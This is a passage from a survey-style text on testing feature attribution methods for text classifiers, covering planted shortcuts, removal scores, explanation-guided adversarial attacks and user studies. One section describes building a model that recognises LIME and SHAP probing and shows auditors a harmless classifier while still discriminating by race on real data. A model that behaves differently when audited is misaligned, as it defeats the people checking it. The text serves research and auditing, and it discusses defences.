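Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed that possibility by giving beer reviews random labels. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles carried information about the label. A classifier that ignored the articles would be right about half the time. Their classifiers were right more than 97 percent of the time, so they must have used the articles.

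Zhou and colleagues' text experiments covered two techniques outside the three families. One was attention, a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. People often read these weights as importance scores. In their first classifier, the articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention. Over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3 percent of the attention, whereas a perfect explanation would have given them close to 100 percent.

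They also tested a version with decoys. The articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were decoys chosen at random, which carried no information. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 percent of the attention on average, and the decoys received about 12.6 percent.

The other technique, the rationale model, first selects some words and then classifies the text from those words alone. Without decoys, these models selected almost exactly the right words in all but one setting. With decoys, they sometimes selected a useless article and missed a useful one. This can happen because a single informative article is enough to reveal the label, and nothing stops the model from adding irrelevant words to its selection.

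Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP only on images, where they planted changes such as watermarks and blurring. SHAP did best, but it gave the altered region only 69 percent of the attribution on average, even when that region covered 40 percent of the image.

### Four attribution methods on planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues' main experiment used text and tested the attribution methods themselves. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts and set each copy's label to match. The copies made the training data 20 percent larger. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

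- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the last two kinds, they also put one of the special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label. This prevented the classifier from treating one token alone as a signal.

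Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On test texts that each contained a shortcut, the BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7 percent of the time. Classifiers trained only on the original data were right 50 percent of the time, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label.

This argument still has a gap. When a review's own sentiment matches the planted label, the classifier might return that label without the token, so the token is enough but not needed. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with texts in which the shortcut always reversed the original label, and got very similar results. This version is fairer than the logistic test because the single token is both enough and needed, so the classifier relies on the same word in every sense.

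They scored each method by precision, here meaning the share of planted tokens among its top-ranked tokens (the top one for single tokens and the top two for the other shortcuts). These are the results for IMDB reviews:

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
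| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbations | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method was best for both networks. The length of the gradient worked very well on BERT, which is surprising for the simplest method in the table. On the LSTM, it found about half of the planted tokens when the shortcut needed two, and it tended to rank one of them at the top and the other far down. In the Wikipedia comments that Bastings and colleagues also used, the top two tokens were enough to find both tokens of the context shortcut for BERT, but for the LSTM one had to go 26 tokens down the ranking on average.

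The single-token test is too easy to show how well methods will do on the harder tests. All four methods scored perfectly on it for the LSTM, but gradient times input dropped to 0.35 when the token's effect depended on context. Real shortcuts often have several parts. Bastings and colleagues mention earlier findings that sentiment classifiers rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" in reviews, where "3" alone means nothing.

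### Small settings with large effects

A method's settings can affect how well it performs more than the choice of method does. One setting is how the user combines a word's gradients into a single score. If the gradient at a word is $(3, -3)$, its length is about 4.2 but its mean is 0. For BERT and single-token shortcuts in SST-2, taking the length gave a precision of 0.99, while taking the mean gave 0.43 at best.

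The choice of baseline for Integrated Gradients had a similar effect. With BERT on IMDB, precision for single tokens was 0.59 with a baseline of zeros, 0.99 with the mask token and 0.28 with the padding token that fills up short inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues had proposed the zero baseline for text. In these tests on BERT, it gave exactly the same precision as gradient times input, which takes less computation. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

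LIME did better with 1,000 perturbations than with 100, but increasing the number to 3,000 hardly helped. Replacing removed words with the unknown token usually worked better than using the mask token. For context shortcuts in SST-2, precision was 0.88 with the unknown token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because the unknown token appeared during BERT's fine-tuning and the mask token did not. Hase and colleagues found that the mask token preserved accuracy well, but they didn't test the unknown token, so the two results are compatible.

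These results come from one training run for each classifier, which is a weakness given how much Zafar and colleagues' explanations varied between runs. The planted tokens also occur nowhere else in the language, so a method that finds "#1" might not find an ordinary word that the classifier has wrongly learned to rely on. The length of a gradient is never negative, so even if it scored perfectly on this test, it wouldn't show which label a word supports.

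### Explanations when there is nothing to find

The reverse test is to check what the methods highlight when no word carries any information. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only periods and commas, another mixed the words "table" and "the" with periods, and a third contained a set of different punctuation marks in random order. Because the labels were random, the classifiers performed at chance level.

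For each test sequence, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token received the highest score. If no position is preferred, each of the 20 should contain the highest-scoring token about 5 percent of the time. They measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1.

On periods and commas with ModernBERT, the plain gradient scored 0.66 for position preference, Integrated Gradients 0.16 and LIME 0.07. The gradient strongly favored the first token of the sequence, while Integrated Gradients tended to pick periods over commas. The preferences also depended on the network. ModernBERT's explanations favored particular positions less than BERT's on two of the three datasets, but favored particular tokens more on all three.

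The output of a network trained on random labels may well depend more on the first token than on the others, so a high score for that token isn't necessarily an error. But LIME showed hardly any preference for the first token in the same networks. Either at least one of the methods is introducing a bias that the networks don't have, or the methods measure such different things that users shouldn't read their highlights in the same way.

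Kamp and colleagues also tried a task with real sentences, where the classifier had to detect statements about causes. Each positive text consisted of three causal sentences, and they included every set of three in all six orders. If position didn't matter, the top-scoring word would be in each position a third of the time. For BERT, it was in the last sentence slightly more often, especially in texts without causal statements. The effects were much smaller than on the artificial data, so the strongest position preferences may appear mainly when a classifier has little information to use.

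### Scores that delete the chosen words

Planting shortcuts requires training a new classifier. For an existing one, researchers usually test whether the chosen words are enough and whether they are needed. The standard names for these scores are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If $m(x)$ is the model's probability for the label, $r$ is the set of chosen words and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them, the scores for one text are

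$$\text{suff} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comp} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r).$$

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose a classifier gives "good food" a 0.90 probability of being positive, "good" alone 0.85 and "food" alone 0.50. The explanation "good" then has a sufficiency score of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.40.

That second number is also the leave-one-out score of "good". For one-word explanations, comprehensiveness and the leave-one-out score are the same by definition, as long as both remove the word in the same way. Leave-one-out therefore gets the best possible comprehensiveness score, whatever the classifier does. With longer explanations the match is no longer exact, but methods that work by removing words keep an advantage over those that don't. Pham and colleagues saw the same effect when the method that scored best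 on such a test changed with the way they removed words.

Zafar and colleagues used a related score, the share of tokens one must remove, starting with the most important, before the label changes. KernelSHAP, which learns from texts with missing tokens, did best for all 16 combinations of dataset and transformer. For BERT on SST-2, the score was 22 percent for KernelSHAP, 38 percent for Integrated Gradients, 50 percent for the plain gradient and 61 percent for a random order. But the plain gradient was better than Integrated Gradients at finding planted shortcuts in BERT. The two studies turned Integrated Gradients into word scores in different ways, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that a good result on a removal test doesn't guarantee a good result on planted words.

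Zafar and colleagues were also troubled that every method beat the random order on classifiers with random top layers, but this seems less of a problem than they suggest. Such a classifier has learned nothing useful in those layers, but its label still depends on some tokens more than others, and a good explanation should identify those tokens.

The scores can also fail in the other direction. Kamp and colleagues calculated both scores for their punctuation sequences and got values close to zero for every method, so the scores didn't single out the plain gradient. The random labels may explain this, because they measured the change in the probability of the label attached to each text. If removing a token makes label 1 less likely, the comprehensiveness score rises for texts with that label and falls by the same amount for texts with the other. When labels are assigned at random, these changes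 cancel out on average, even if the token has a large effect.

Removal scores are still useful to some users, those who want to know what happens to the output without these words. But they are a poor way to choose between a method that removes words and one that doesn't.

### Tests on language models, anchors and attacks

Most of these experiments used BERT or older networks. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied a language model, GPT-2 Small, and attributed predictions to its internal features instead of to words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, many of which seem to have a recognizable meaning. They trained a small classifier to predict a review's sentiment from these features and applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input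 to it.

They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the probability of "wonderful" changed relative to "awful". The three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But their scores had correlations of at most 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and did not reliably predict the direction. Agreement between the methods was therefore poor evidence that the methods were right about GPT-2.

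The attributions explain the small classifier, but the effects were measured in GPT-2, so the low correlations don't necessarily mean that the methods failed. A feature can help predict sentiment without much influencing GPT-2's next word, so an attribution could describe the small classifier perfectly and still do badly on this test.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They measured how well the scores separated changed features from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. The near-chance result for deletions is a particular concern for negative predictions, since a label such as "not spam" can depend on what a message lacks.

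GPT-2 Small and ModernBERT both have fewer than 150 million parameters, so these results may not carry over to the far larger models that people now prompt to classify text. None of the tests includes adversarial attacks, and only Lopardo and Garreau's includes anchors. Anchors would be easy to add to Bastings and colleagues' design. The label should stay the same under nearly every perturbation that keeps the planted token, so one could count how often the anchor search returns that token rather than another word.

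Adversarial attacks would need a different test. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, so it can't replace a made-up token such as "#1", which has none. It also skips stop words, including the grammatical articles that Zhou and colleagues planted. A fair test would tie the label to an ordinary word with several close synonyms, then check how often a successful attack replaces only that word.

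## Can one method be used to check another?

We can check an explanation of an existing classifier by deriving a prediction from one method and testing it with another. For example, if an attribution method gives a word a high score, attacks that involve the word should turn out differently from attacks that don't.

One method can check another only if the two are reasonably independent, so we can't check leave-one-out scores with TextFooler, which uses those scores to choose which words to replace.

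### Attributions that predict which attacks fail

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested such a prediction on a network that answers questions about a paragraph. They used AddSent, an attack by Jia and Liang that adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph. AddSent takes a statement that would answer the question and replaces its nouns and adjectives with antonyms and its names with similar names. The new sentence looks like an answer but doesn't change the correct one.

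One question was "Where according to gross state product does Victoria rank in Australia?" Integrated Gradients, with an empty question as the baseline, gave "Australia" a high score. Adding the sentence "According to net state product, Adelaide ranks 7 in New Zealand" did not fool the network, and Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected this was because the sentence lacked the word "Australia".

They formed this idea by studying 100 attacks, then tested it on 1,000 cases that the network had answered correctly before the attack. The attack fooled the network in 508 of them. Attacks failed 63 percent of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution, and 40 percent of the time otherwise. These figures imply groups of about 400 and 600 cases, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

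The attributions came from the original paragraph, before a sentence was added, yet they helped predict what the network would do with a different input. This is good evidence that they contain information about the network. However, leaving any question word out of the added sentence makes it less like the question, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of leaving out highly attributed words from that of leaving out others. Mudrakarta and colleagues restored highly attributed nouns in some failed attacks, which then succeeded. But in three of the five examples they show, they also put the new sentence at the start of the paragraph, which alone could have made a difference.

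Their experiment on a network that answers questions about pictures has a better control. They put a phrase with no real content in front of every question. Some phrases used words that often had high attributions, and others used words that rarely did. Without any phrase, the network's accuracy was 61.1 percent.

| Words in the phrase | Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High attribution | "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
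| High attribution | "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| High attribution | "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| Low attribution | "tell me" | 51.3% |
| Low attribution | "answer this" | 55.7% |
| Low attribution | "answer this for me" | 49.8% |

If an attacker can try all three phrases in a group, accuracy falls to 19 percent with the high-attribution phrases and 46.9 percent with the others. Length doesn't explain the gap, because "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words. A network that answers questions about tables gave a similar result. Its accuracy fell from 33.5 to 3.3 percent with phrases built from influential words, and to 27.1 percent with control phrases. The main weakness is that Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote only a few phrases of each kind, by hand.

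They also tested whether words with low attributions could change without affecting the answer. The picture network correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical some white bricks were, and still answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were. When they replaced the subject of a question with a noun that consistently had a low attribution, 75.6 percent of the correct answers stayed the same. This result is harder to interpret because they don't report how many answers would stay the same if a highly attributed word were replaced. The network also kept 44 percent of its original accuracy when the question was empty, so many of its answers depended mainly on the picture.

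### Why high scores predict attacks only weakly

Adversarial examples written by people offer another test of attribution. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analyzes attacks by 43 crowd workers on a RoBERTa classifier of IMDb reviews. The collection has 170 attacks, including some that failed, and the analysis covers only those that preserved the review's sentiment.

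For each attack, Mozes and colleagues averaged the leave-one-out scores of the replaced words. The correlation between this average and the attack's success was 0.26, so the scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in success. Across individual rounds of editing, the correlation between the scores and the fall in the classifier's confidence was only 0.12.

We should expect a weak correlation, because leave-one-out scores don't include the effect of the new word, so the result is poor evidence that the scores are wrong. It is also limited evidence that they are right, since the workers saw the scores as highlighting while they wrote, and Mozes and colleagues can't tell whether the workers used the highlighting.

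The result from Mudrakarta and colleagues is about the same size, though it looks more impressive. Across their 1,000 attacks, the correlation between whether the added sentence contained the important words and whether the attack succeeded is about 0.23. In both studies, attribution is better than chance at predicting which attacks succeed, but it leaves most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

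### Attacks that choose words by explanation

Some attacks use an explanation method to decide which words to replace. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this for attackers who see only the model's label. Leave-one-out rarely helps such attackers, because deleting one word seldom changes the label. LimeAttack masks several words at a time, fits LIME's linear model to the resulting labels, and replaces the words with the largest weights first. It uses only as many perturbations as the text has words, about 18 for an average short film review.

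Even this rough version of LIME made attacks more successful. LimeAttack succeeded against BERT on 39.3 percent of short film reviews, compared with 30.1 percent when it chose words at random. On SST-2, the figures were 36.5 and 32.1 percent. Since random choice achieved most of this success, only the difference of four to nine points is evidence for LIME's scores. When attackers could see probabilities, LIME and leave-one-out had nearly the same success rate, and leave-one-out needed slightly fewer replacements.

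An attack can also succeed when the explanation guiding it describes something other than the classifier under attack. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to select the words that best predict the labels in one dataset, then used its scores to attack classifiers of another dataset. A selector trained on Yelp reviews ranked the words in IMDb reviews without querying the BERT classifier under attack. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.2 to 11.3 percent, while TextFooler, which queries BERT to rank words, reduced it to 11.9 percent.

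The selector had presumably learned which words express opinions in reviews generally, and almost any sentiment classifier will depend on some of them. An attack guided by an explanation can therefore succeed even if the explanation contains nothing specific to the model. A better check compares the explanation with both a random ranking and a ranking from a different model. By that standard, BERT's own leave-one-out scores had a small advantage. TextFooler, which used them, changed an average of 18.7 words per review, while Explain2Attack changed 22.

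### Finding words that an attacker has changed

Attribution can also help detect an attack. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) rank the words of a text by the length of their gradients, then mask the top 20 one at a time and measure how far each mask moves the average of the model's final hidden states. A small network, trained on original and altered texts, uses these distances and the gradients to predict whether someone has altered the text.

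In one example, an attacker changed "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "awful" in the original moved the average by 0.014, and masking "terrible" in the altered text moved it by 0.028. Across all the experiments, masking words with large gradients had about 1.93 times as much effect in altered texts as in original ones. For randomly chosen words, the ratio was 1.88, so altered texts are more sensitive to masking largely regardless of whether the masked words have large gradients.

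Choosing words by gradient still improved detection. Averaged over 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, the detector was right 88.5 percent of the time with those words and 77.5 percent with random ones. On Yelp reviews with one to six changed words, the 20 highest-ranked words included more than 80 percent of the changed ones.

Applying attribution to adversarial examples is a useful test because the attacker's edits are known exactly. But it only tests whether attribution finds the new words, which push the model toward the wrong label, not whether it finds the words that supported the original label.

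The detector needs examples of attacks to learn from and access to gradients. It also does poorly on some new kinds of attack. A version trained on misspellings had an F1 score of 0.94 on misspellings and 0.65 on word replacements chosen by BERT.

### Explanations that change while the label stays the same

An attacker can also target the explanation and leave the prediction alone. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, built an attack that works as follows:

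1. Blank out each word in turn and measure how much the attribution of the whole text changes.
2. Starting with the word that caused the largest change, ask a language model for 15 replacements.
3. Discard any replacement that changes the label.
4. Keep the one that moves the attribution furthest from the original, then continue with the next word.

When "press" was changed to "hit" in "press the delete key", a sentiment classifier remained at least 95 percent confident in the label "negative". But the word scores before and after the change had a correlation of −0.05, so the two explanations were almost unrelated.

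To compare attacks, Ivankay and colleagues divide the change in the attribution $A$ by the change in the text:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}.$$

The maximum is over similar texts $\tilde{s}$ with the same label as $s$. The attribution distance $d$ is 0 when the two sets of scores correlate perfectly and 1 when they are exact opposites. For the delete key, $d$ is about 0.53, the text distance $d_s$ is a little under 0.02, and the ratio is about 30. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention on six types of classifier, including BERT and RoBERTa, and all were vulnerable. They left defenses to future work.

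Ivankay and colleagues assume that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations. This seems reasonable, but the hand-written classifier is an exception. If we change "Not bad, good food" to "Not bad, fine food", a reader sees almost no difference and the label stays positive. The Shapley values change completely:

| Text | "not" | "bad" | "good" or "fine" | "food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
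| "Not bad, good food" | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| "Not bad, fine food" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rows is −1/3 even though every value is correct, because the classifier gives the same label for a different reason once "good" is gone. A changed explanation may therefore reflect a change in what the model uses, and the experiment doesn't distinguish this from a fault in the attribution method. Some of the edits also change the meaning of the text. One replaced "the streak" with "the steelers" in a sports story, adding a team name that a topic classifier could reasonably use.

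An explanation of a classifier's prediction for one sentence may not apply to a close paraphrase, so anyone making a general claim should explain the predictions for several versions of the text.

### Classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP

A dishonest developer could build a classifier that behaves well only when someone tries to explain it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploit the fact that these methods query the model with perturbations that often look unlike real data. They combine a biased classifier $f$ with a harmless one $\psi$:

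$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A third classifier, the detector, determines which case applies. Slack and colleagues train it to distinguish real records from copies perturbed in the way that LIME or SHAP would perturb them.

They tested the idea on three datasets, including the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The biased classifier predicted reoffending from race alone, and the harmless one used invented features unrelated to race. They report that LIME and SHAP did not identify race as an important feature for any test record, although the combined classifier still discriminated by race on real data.

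In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the defendants' records and got nearly identical results. They also confirmed that the deception depends on the detector's accuracy. LIME failed abruptly once the detector's F1 score rose above about 0.75, while SHAP got gradually worse from about 0.5. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that counterfactual explanations are vulnerable to manipulation too.

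The deception requires a developer who wants to mislead, can guess which explanation method an auditor will use, and can recognize that method's perturbations. These experiments used tables, so they don't prove that it works on text. It probably would, because text with missing words is often easy to recognize, and a mask or unknown token immediately reveals a perturbation. The default Anchors code could have the same weakness because it inserts placeholders.

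Suppose a bank's complaints filter judges complete messages by the customer's name but judges fragments by the complaint. LIME would report that the filter relies on the complaint, because LIME tests it on fragments made by deleting words. Replacing one ordinary name with another in complete messages would expose the bias, because the filter has to judge these realistic messages the same way it judges those from real customers.

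One proposed defense looks for outputs that are abnormal given the input. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) reports that this defense can detect the deception and recover the features that matter. It worked better for SHAP than for LIME because SHAP's perturbations are more realistic. The defense needs a collection of realistic examples, which may be expensive, and an auditor may have to send queries slowly to avoid suspicion.

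Chauhan and colleagues propose multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. In their tests, the combination stayed reliable until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME. But they used detectors built to recognize either LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair test needs one built for the combination. They also describe SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but Shapley values can be negative, as the one for "bad" was in "Hardly ever bad". The product of two negative scores is positive, so multiplying them could make evidence against a label look like evidence for it.

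### How to test whether a model ignores negation

Mudrakarta and colleagues used attribution to find possible weaknesses, then edited questions to test them. We can extend this approach with anchors and an adversarial attack. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the hand-written rule wants to test the claim that our classifier ignores negation.

An auditor can begin with feature attribution. In "not good food", the Shapley value of "good" is 1 and that of "not" is 0. If "not" scores close to zero in many reviews, it is worth testing whether the model ignores the word, though a score near zero can also result from effects that cancel out. A large score would show that the model responds to "not", but perhaps only as a generally negative word, in which case "not" would also push "not bad" toward a negative label.

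Next, the auditor edits many texts that were not used to form the claim. The auditor adds "not" to one copy of each text, where it reverses the meaning, and adds a word such as "really" in the same place in a second copy. The second copy shows how often the label changes just because the text has an extra word. The edited texts should read naturally, because broken text can cause odd behavior and natural text makes deliberate deception harder.

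The edits must cover both positive and negative texts. Our classifier labels both "good food" and "not good food" positive, which supports the claim. But it labels "bad food" negative and "not bad food" positive, so the claim is false. An auditor who edited only positive reviews would have missed this.

The number of edits also matters. If none of 300 randomly chosen texts changes label, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of similar texts would change label. If 1 percent would, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 texts would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049.

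Anchors can then suggest where the pattern holds. The anchor for "not good food" is "good", while the anchor for "not bad food" is "not" and "bad" together. This points to a narrower claim, that the classifier ignores negation in texts that contain "good". An anchor's precision is measured only on perturbations of one text, so the auditor should test that claim on new texts that contain "good".

Finally, the auditor uses an attack to search for exceptions to the narrower claim. The attack should add, remove and move words such as "not", "never" and "hardly" while keeping "good" in place. TextFooler's standard settings are unsuitable because they skip stop words. The attack can't find an exception for our classifier, since "good" guarantees a positive label. With a transformer, the auditor usually can't check every possible edit, so failing to find an exception supports only a weaker conclusion.

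| Step | Outcome | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | "Not" scores near zero in most texts | The claim is worth testing |
| Attribution | "Not" has large scores | The model responds to the word, but may not treat it as negation |
| Edits | Adding "not" changes labels no more often than adding "really" | The model largely ignores this form of negation in texts like these |
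| Edits | Labels change as a reader's would | The claim is false for these texts |
| Edits | "Not" makes both "good" and "bad" texts look more negative | The model treats "not" as a negative word |
| Anchors | The anchor omits "not", and the label also holds in new texts with and without "not" | The anchor's words probably mark a group of texts where negation has little effect |
| Anchors | The anchor includes "not" | Negation may matter in this kind of text, so the auditor should check with more edits |
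| Attack | A change in negation alone reverses a label | The model does not always ignore negation, but the exception may be rare |
| Attack | The search finds no exception | No exception exists among the edits it tried |

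## Do these explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Many people see only the explanation and, unlike an auditor, can't keep querying the model. If they have learned something from the explanation, they should be able to predict the model's output on inputs they haven't seen. Researchers call a model simulatable when people can do this, and they test simulatability in two ways. In forward simulation, people study some explained predictions and then predict the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its prediction and explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

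Suppose someone has seen only an explanation of our classifier's label for "Not bad, good food". The anchor "good" lets them predict correctly that "Good service" is positive, but it doesn't apply to "Bad service". The simplified LIME weights were 0.75 for "good" and 0.25 each for "not" and "bad", and an empty text scores 0. "Bad service" therefore scores 0.25, which correctly suggests a negative label. But "Not bad service" scores exactly 0.5, so the weights don't indicate either label, although the classifier labels it positive.

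### The 2018 study of anchors and LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME and anchors with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. In two tasks with tabular data, the students predicted whether a model would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 and whether a model would forecast that a released prisoner would be arrested again. In the other two tasks, they predicted which of five possible answers a model would give to questions about a picture. Each student used LIME for one task of each type and anchors for the other.

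The instructions were to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision is therefore the share of the students' answers that were right, and perceived coverage is the share of questions they chose to answer. These are the results before any explanation and after one:

| Task | Explanation | Precision | Perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
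| Income | None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| Income | LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| Income | Anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Rearrest | None | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| Rearrest | LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| Rearrest | Anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| First picture | None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
| First picture | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| First picture | Anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
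| Second picture | None | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| Second picture | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| Second picture | Anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

Students with anchors were faster in every task and usually more precise, but they answered far fewer questions. Multiplying precision by coverage gives the rough share of all questions that students got right, which was higher with LIME in all four tasks. For the first picture, students with LIME got about 41 percent of the questions right and 30 percent wrong, compared with about 30 percent right and 2 percent wrong for those with an anchor. Anchors mainly helped students know when not to answer, which matters most when a wrong prediction has serious consequences.

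A second explanation changed some results considerably. On the income data, precision fell from 100 to 87.4 percent with anchors and rose from 68.3 to 89.9 percent with LIME. On the rearrest data, LIME's precision fell from 98.1 to 72.9 percent. The study had only 26 students, so the individual figures are probably imprecise.

None of the four tasks used a text classifier. The picture tasks came closest, because the explanations selected words from the question, but the model's answer also depended on the picture.

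### When people have to answer every question

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested a neural network that classifies excerpts from film reviews, and also used the income data. Their 32 participants, all undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses.

The test was designed so that only the explanations could account for an improvement. Participants first saw examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for a set of test inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same test inputs again. They had to answer every question. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so guessing the true label didn't help. Participants never saw explanations for the test inputs themselves.

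In a test of text classifiers in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess. This can give away the answer, for example by showing that most of the evidence favors one label.

Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a method that shows a path across the decision boundary. It generates 10,000 perturbations of the input and picks the one that gets a different label with the fewest edits. Participants see the edits one at a time, with the change in the model's score after each. A fourth method shows the stored example, called a prototype, that is most similar to the input, and a fifth combines all the others. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Before seeing the explanations, they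 averaged 62.7 percent accuracy on text and 70.7 percent on the income data.

| Method | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Path across the boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

LIME on the income data is the only clear improvement here, and even that is uncertain, because if no method worked and the ten comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant about 40 percent of the time. When Hase and Bansal instead grouped the results by type of test, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 ± 8.6 points, and no other method had a clear effect.

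These results look very different from those of 2018, when anchors had a large advantage in precision on three of the four tasks. The most likely reason is that participants could no longer skip questions. A participant whose anchor covers a quarter of the inputs has to guess on the rest. The two studies are therefore compatible, as anchors may help people recognize the cases they can predict without improving their predictions on the others. The intervals are also wide enough that anchors could have improved accuracy on text by ten points or reduced it by seven.

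One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how an anchor can fail in a counterfactual test. The model labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Participants had to predict the label after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The new label was negative, and across all the methods only 7 of 13 responses were right. The anchor gave no information about what would happen without "bittersweet". LIME gave the changed words very small weights, which wrongly suggested that the label would stay the same.

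### Can people edit a text to change the label?

People may learn a few useful facts about a model and still be unable to predict its labels, because that requires weighing everything in a text. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore also asked people to edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its label ("genuine" or "fake"). Participants could not change the experience a review described, so a successful edit was an adversarial example written by a person.

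The 173 participants practiced on 20 reviews, where they could try out edits and watch the prediction and the explanation change. They were tested on ten others without explanations. After every two practice reviews they did one test review, because participants in Hase and Bansal's study had found it hard to remember what they had learned. These are the results for a BERT classifier:

| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Labels reversed in the test | Fall in confidence in the test |
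|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Weights from a linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. LIME and Integrated Gradients didn't clearly improve their edits in the test either, although Integrated Gradients had helped while it was visible. Participants did pay attention to LIME, since the first word they replaced in a review was among the top fifth of LIME's highlighted words 67 percent of the time.

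The most successful explanation came from a simpler model. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88 percent of them. They showed participants the 20 words that counted most toward each label. Participants with these lists reversed labels about 19 percentage points more often than the group without explanations (95 percent interval, 11 to 27 points). The linear model's weights alone had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

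A word list applies to every review and includes words that a person could add, whereas highlighting covers a single review and only shows what to remove or replace. In the test, 18 percent of the insertions contained a listed word. This suggests that people who want to predict or influence what a model does on new texts need general information about it, which explanations of single predictions provide only indirectly.

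### A true account or an easier format?

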